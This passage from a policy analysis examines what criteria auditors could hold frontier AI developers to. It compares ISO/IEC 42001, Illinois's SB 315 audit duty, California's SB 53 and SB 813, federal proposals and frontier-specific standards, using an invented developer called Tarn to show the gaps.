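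The weakness is that the company decides whether a risk belongs in its objectives and how much of it is acceptable, so the developers that most need the discipline are the least likely to include the risk. Gomez and colleagues also find that the internal use of models before release remains largely outside external assurance, which suggests that developers have not been quick to widen its scope.

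Even when a developer includes a risk in its management system, ISO/IEC 42001 governs only the process for managing it, and the developer decides what to commit to. Tarn's auditor could enforce "threefold" because Tarn had written it down, and would have enforced "tenfold" if Tarn had written that instead. Suppose that Anthropic's policy had been part of its certified management system throughout. An auditor in 2025 would have checked whether the company was keeping a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, while one in late 2026 would have checked a promise to delay in two particular situations. Both could have found full conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, although the company had given up much of the commitment in between.

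The reply mostly fails for EN 18286, because a wider scope brings no presumption of conformity for a general-purpose model. It is hardly needed for the Code, because the Code's four risks are in scope for every signatory.

The reply therefore works best for a developer that has already made specific promises. An auditor can then use ISO/IEC 42001 to check that staff ran the tests, installed the filters and recorded the exceptions, which is useful. Outsiders still don't know whether Anthropic or OpenAI has made its safety framework part of its certified management system, though either company could easily tell them.

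## What are frontier developers audited against instead?

US legislators have mostly chosen the developer's own safety framework as the audit criterion, and only Illinois has made the audit compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act's audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

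### What an Illinois auditor will compare

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". These developers have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

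"This Section" refers to Section 10, which sets some criteria itself and takes others from the company's own framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. Akerman, a US law firm, describes the audits as checks on whether developers follow their stated protocols.

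The framework must cover ten subjects, but it only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. The table shows who decides the content of some of the criteria.

| Criterion in Section 10 | Who sets the content |
|---|---|
| Review the framework at least once a year | Legislature |
| Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Legislature |
| Publish a transparency report by the time a new model is deployed | Legislature |
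| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Legislature (every three months), unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule |
| Follow the thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Developer |
| Apply safeguards after a model reaches a threshold | Developer |
| Use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Developer |

The Act is stricter about which dangers count. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer therefore can't leave biological weapons out of its framework, though it arguably could leave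 them out of a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001.

Tarn, the invented developer, released its model with the old filters because its biology trial gave a multiplier of 2.4, below its own threefold threshold. The Illinois auditor would find that Tarn had followed its framework. If the multiplier had been 3.6, the same release would have deviated from the framework, and Tarn could have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

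Tarn could also raise its threshold to tenfold. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days of making the change, and the auditor could check that it did. But the Act sets no standard for a good justification, and Tarn could release a model under the new threshold during those 30 days, before anyone outside knew about the change.

Section 10 gives the auditor one other criterion. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If Tarn announced that its small trial had proved the model safe, an auditor could question the announcement even if Tarn had followed its framework.

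The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor can check it only through any commitments on incidents in the company's framework. The framework duty and the audits both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little or no history of compliance with the Illinois law to examine, although California has required similar frameworks since January 2026.

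The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The Act defines neither phrase, so two auditors could disagree about whether one test that Tarn missed was a material deviation.

### Can an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate count in Illinois?

Section 10 does not name any outside standard. A developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a company promised in its framework to remain certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor could check whether it had kept its certification. If it promised only to "consider" relevant standards, the auditor would have almost nothing to check.

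The Act also requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This covers the auditor's conduct, such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence, and does not supply criteria for the developer. It may still affect the audit, because an auditor who follows the IAASB's rules has to ask whether the criteria are suitable. The presumption in favour of criteria laid down by law applies much more readily to the Act's deadlines than to a threshold that Tarn wrote.

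A separate provision lets a developer comply with the Act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. One condition is that the federal text requires independent audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting. Neither an ISO certificate nor adherence to the EU Code would qualify, because neither is federal.

Readers of the audit report may not see all the criteria. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and security details from both the report and the framework. The auditor is entitled to the unredacted versions, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. If Tarn redacted its threefold threshold, for example,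 the public could learn that Tarn had complied with the threshold without learning what it was.

### California, New York and the voluntary route

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish frameworks and comply with them, but neither requires an audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit of whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law in 2025. An auditor hired voluntarily in either state could still use the developer's framework and the statute as criteria.

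California returned to the subject in 2026 with two laws. SB 813 creates a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that a state agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that on 9 September the state enacted both SB 813 and a companion law on registering AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 states that it does not require developers to undergo an audit, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its author, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

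SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). For a frontier developer, the most relevant state law is SB 53, which mainly requires the company to follow its own framework. A covered audit could therefore use the same criteria as in Illinois.

The verification organisations may also use their own criteria. An applicant must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods. This gives California a source of criteria that Illinois lacks. However, an auditor that competes for voluntary clients has a reason not to choose very demanding criteria. The main protection against this is the agency's power to suspend or terminate a designation for failing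 to follow "appropriate standards".

California comes closest to giving credit for an outside standard. By January 2028, the agency must identify and consider existing standards, including those of national and international standards bodies. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law names no standard, but if the agency identified ISO/IEC 42001, a developer could show a court an audit under it, and the court would decide how much the audit proved.

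The first version of the bill was much more generous to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes it as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified. Weak criteria could then have left victims without a remedy. The enacted law instead treats an audit as evidence, which carries less weight if the audit is weak.

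Outside the frontier field, the original 2024 version of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the benchmarks for judging a company's risk management programme. Conformity with the standard could also form part of a defence for a company that found and fixed its own violation. Both provisions concerned discrimination by AI used for consequential decisions such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. Legislators have since amended the law, so a company would need to check the version in force before relying on either provision.

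In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press reported a voluntary accord of 29 September between President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company would not break the law if its auditor used undemanding criteria.

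### From compliance to adequacy

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that would require more of auditors than Illinois does. According to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. The organisation would check compliance with the Act and assess whether the company's framework, governance and risk reduction are adequate.

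The word "adequacy" matters because an auditor could find that Tarn's promise was too weak even if Tarn had kept it. The auditor would have the right to interview staff as well as see records, whereas Illinois entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary but does not expressly mention interviews. It is harder to say what the auditor would measure adequacy against. The federal centre would write standards of practice for the verification organisations and voluntary standards for securing AI systems, but it is not clear that either would specify how much biological risk is too much.

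In the same month, Anthropic proposed a similar plan, which the committee reproduces. An evaluator with no financial interest in a developer would review the developer's risk report and say whether it was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. METR's review of Anthropic's own report questioned whether the company had already crossed one of its thresholds, which shows how useful such reviews can be. But they are closer to expert opinion than to an audit against criteria, so another equally competent reviewer could reach a different view.

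The table compares the texts.

| Text | Status | What an auditor would compare the company with |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | Section 10 of the Act and the company's own framework |
| California SB 53 | Law, no audit duty | In a voluntary audit, the statute and the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, no audit duty | In a voluntary audit, the statute and the company's own framework |
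| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary audits | State law, and possibly the verification organisation's own methods |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No legally binding criteria |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | The Act, plus a judgement on whether the company's framework is adequate |

Virginia is further behind. DLA Piper reports that a new state law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a scheme of verification organisations would be feasible.

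### Criteria written for frontier AI

Some criteria designed for frontier AI apply to evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in 2025. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as a voluntary standard and checklist that third-party evaluators can use to show that they had "a baseline level of independence, access, and transparency". It sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

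AEF-1 would usefully supplement the EU Code, because an auditor could use the checklist to judge whether external evaluators had the "adequate" access that the Code requires. It would not help the auditor decide whether Tarn's model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator could meet every item on the checklist and still find that the model makes a biological attack much easier.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit thoroughness, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would have deep access for months and would examine governance, security and safety processes as well as the systems themselves. They could also interview staff about how things work in practice. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the broadest audit scope yet proposed, but would add a test of whether staff understand their own work.

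The levels would make audit reports easier to compare. A reader who learned that Tarn had an AAL-1 audit would know not to expect much assurance from it. But an auditor can thoroughly examine a weak commitment, so a high level of assurance does not replace a demanding criterion.

#### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who co-wrote the paper with Bodkin, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a system of private regulators in 2026. Governments would license private bodies to verify compliance and require AI developers to use them. California's verification organisations and those in the federal draft follow a similar model, but California does not require developers to use them.

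Omidyar Network, an investment and grant-making organisation, argued for this division of labour when it supported an earlier version of SB 813. The state would choose the outcomes it wanted, such as safety and security, and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. This way, legislators would not need to know how to test a model for biological risk, and verifiers could change their tests without waiting for a new law.

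Someone still has to turn "safety" into a criterion. Suppose the state required that a model not "materially" increase the risk of a biological attack. One verifier might accept a model that triples the risk, while another might reject any model that multiplies it by more than 1.5. If Tarn could choose between them, it would have a reason to choose the first. The state could prevent this by setting the number itself, but then it would need the expertise that the verifiers were supposed to supply.

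The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have partly done this. A seven-member commission would have written two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The upper tier had to include criteria for whether the level of risk was appropriate given foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm. The enacted law omits the commission and the two tiers, and instead requires the agency to convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature.

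#### What a frontier standard would contain

The US standards agency NIST has extended its general AI risk framework with a profile for generative AI. Ziosi and colleagues treat the profile and the EU Code as early government-backed attempts at risk management for frontier AI, and also cite outlines by individual researchers. NIST's profile is voluntary guidance, so an auditor could record a nonconformity against it only if the company had promised to follow it.

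The recommendations by Ziosi and colleagues are the most useful outline of what a future standard could require. They would have a company:

- define risk, and say which baseline it uses if it counts only the risk its model adds to what already exists
- explain each threshold in terms of how severe and how likely the harm is
- set triggers for when a model needs deeper analysis
- say how it combines results from several kinds of test
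- decide in advance which options a result can lead to, such as proceeding, adding safeguards, stopping development or withholding release
- assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain how it weighs that risk against the benefits

A future standard could turn each of these into an auditable requirement. Most concern method, so the company would still choose its thresholds. The requirements would also make companies easier to compare. At present, a reader can't tell whether Tarn's threefold multiplier represents more or less danger than another company's "significant" help. If both companies had to state the probability and severity they had in mind, the reader would at least know which was accepting more risk.

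### Three options for the criteria

An auditor could judge a frontier developer against the developer's own framework, a general standard, or a general standard with an annex on frontier AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate for the general standard. The annex is hypothetical, and its content here follows the recommendations above.

| | Own framework | General standard | General standard with a frontier annex |
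|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The developer | A standards body | A standards body, with the developer filling in some numbers |
| Who can change them | The developer, often within weeks | The standards body, usually after years | The standards body, which could revise the annex more often |
| What the auditor could say about Tarn's 2.4 | Below the threefold threshold, so Tarn complied | The trial is too small to give consistent results | The trial is too small, and Tarn hasn't justified "threefold" or allowed for uncertainty |
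| Main weakness | Tarn can promise less | No minimum for any dangerous capability | Experts may not agree on one |

The annex would have to be mandatory for any company that trained a frontier model. If companies could opt out of its requirements, as they can with the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, Tarn could use a lenient risk assessment to exclude the requirement to justify its threshold.

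#### Speed

Ziosi and colleagues give the main argument for company frameworks, that they are specific and quick to change. Standards bodies work by consensus and revise their texts slowly; IEC's review periods range from 3 to 12 years. At the rate Gomez and colleagues give for major releases, a developer would have released about 11 models between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the citation of EN 18286.

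Business groups cite the slowness of standards bodies as a strength. The California Chamber of Commerce, opposing the proposed commission, argued that established bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that no seven people could match their expertise across healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. This was a good objection to a commission for all uses of AI, but it is weaker for frontier models, which involve few companies and a short list of catastrophic risks.

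Frequent changes also make frameworks harder to audit, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues' praise for agility doesn't settle. Anthropic changed its policy four times in just over three months in 2026. Some changes to a framework respond to better tests, while others relax a promise that has become inconvenient, and an auditor who reads only the current version cannot tell which is which. Illinois's requirement to publish justifications will help.

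An annex could separate what changes quickly from what does not. The requirement to justify a threshold, test against it and allow for uncertainty should remain sensible for many years. A list of current biology tests might be out of date in six months, so it would be better kept in a separate document that a small expert group could revise. If the drafters wrote the tests into the standard itself, the annex would again be slow to update.

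#### Neutrality

The IAASB's test requires suitable criteria to be neutral, which makes the audited developer an awkward choice to write them. Akerman's commentary on the Illinois approach describes a transparency requirement that leaves the public and others to judge ("buyer beware"). Still, a broken promise is easier to prove than a failure to be safe, and publishing a framework exposes a weak one to criticism. That criticism depends on readers knowing enough to recognise a weak threshold and being able to see it unredacted.

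A general standard is neutral between developers because no single developer writes it. But auditing Tarn against ISO/IEC 42001 would leave the auditor relying on "threefold" again, though it would also confirm that Tarn had documented it properly.

Business groups in California also want independent standards. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations argued that auditors should be "standards-based and standards-bound professionals". They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. The Assembly committee thought this absence, more than any lack of interest, explained why California had not enacted an audit requirement.

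If legislators wait for standards before requiring audits, few auditors will gain the experience that good standards depend on. Anthropic's answer in 2024 was to prototype a testing regime and learn from the evidence, because it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules modelled on those for aviation, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks. He also wanted governments to be able to block models that failed "high standards of safety". But nobody has yet set a numerical limit for frontier models like the one aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures.

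Illinois is in effect piloting audits of developers against their own promises. The first reports, due from 2028, should show which promises auditors can check and which they interpret differently. Legislators or standards bodies could then use the reports to write better criteria, if the redactions leave enough detail.

#### Capture

Capture occurs when the companies under a rule gain control over its content or enforcement. A company framework has no protection against this, since the developer writes it. The law limits the damage by requiring the developer to publish its changes to the framework and by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The ban does not cover the audit fee, which the developer still pays, although in Illinois the fee must not depend on the result.

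Companies can influence audit laws too. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill. Their involvement does not show that the law is weak, and it plainly needed some clarity about what an audit should include. But when a company supports a duty to follow its own framework, it largely controls how strict that duty is.

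Standards bodies face a similar difficulty, as the dispute over industry's share of the European AI committee shows. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors might expose one another's weak practices, since a company that already runs expensive tests would gain if its rivals had to run them too. But they might also agree on standards that require only what all of them already do. The law doesn't set the number of seats for either group.

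Encode, an advocacy group, had a related concern about the proposed California commission, most of whose members the governor would have appointed. It wanted the legislature to choose a meaningful share of them so that no single branch of government had too much influence. The bill's author agreed to two legislative appointments, but the final law did not include the commission. Concentrating the power to write criteria in a government agency would protect that power from developers only as long as the agency remained independent.

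Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for verifiers, so that an evaluator would not depend financially on any one developer. This is a better remedy than disclosure rules because it removes some of the financial pressure rather than only disclosing it. An annex would also prevent verifiers from attracting clients with easier criteria, but only if it set a minimum that they could not lower. Experts would have to agree on that minimum, which has so far proved much harder than agreeing on the procedure around it.
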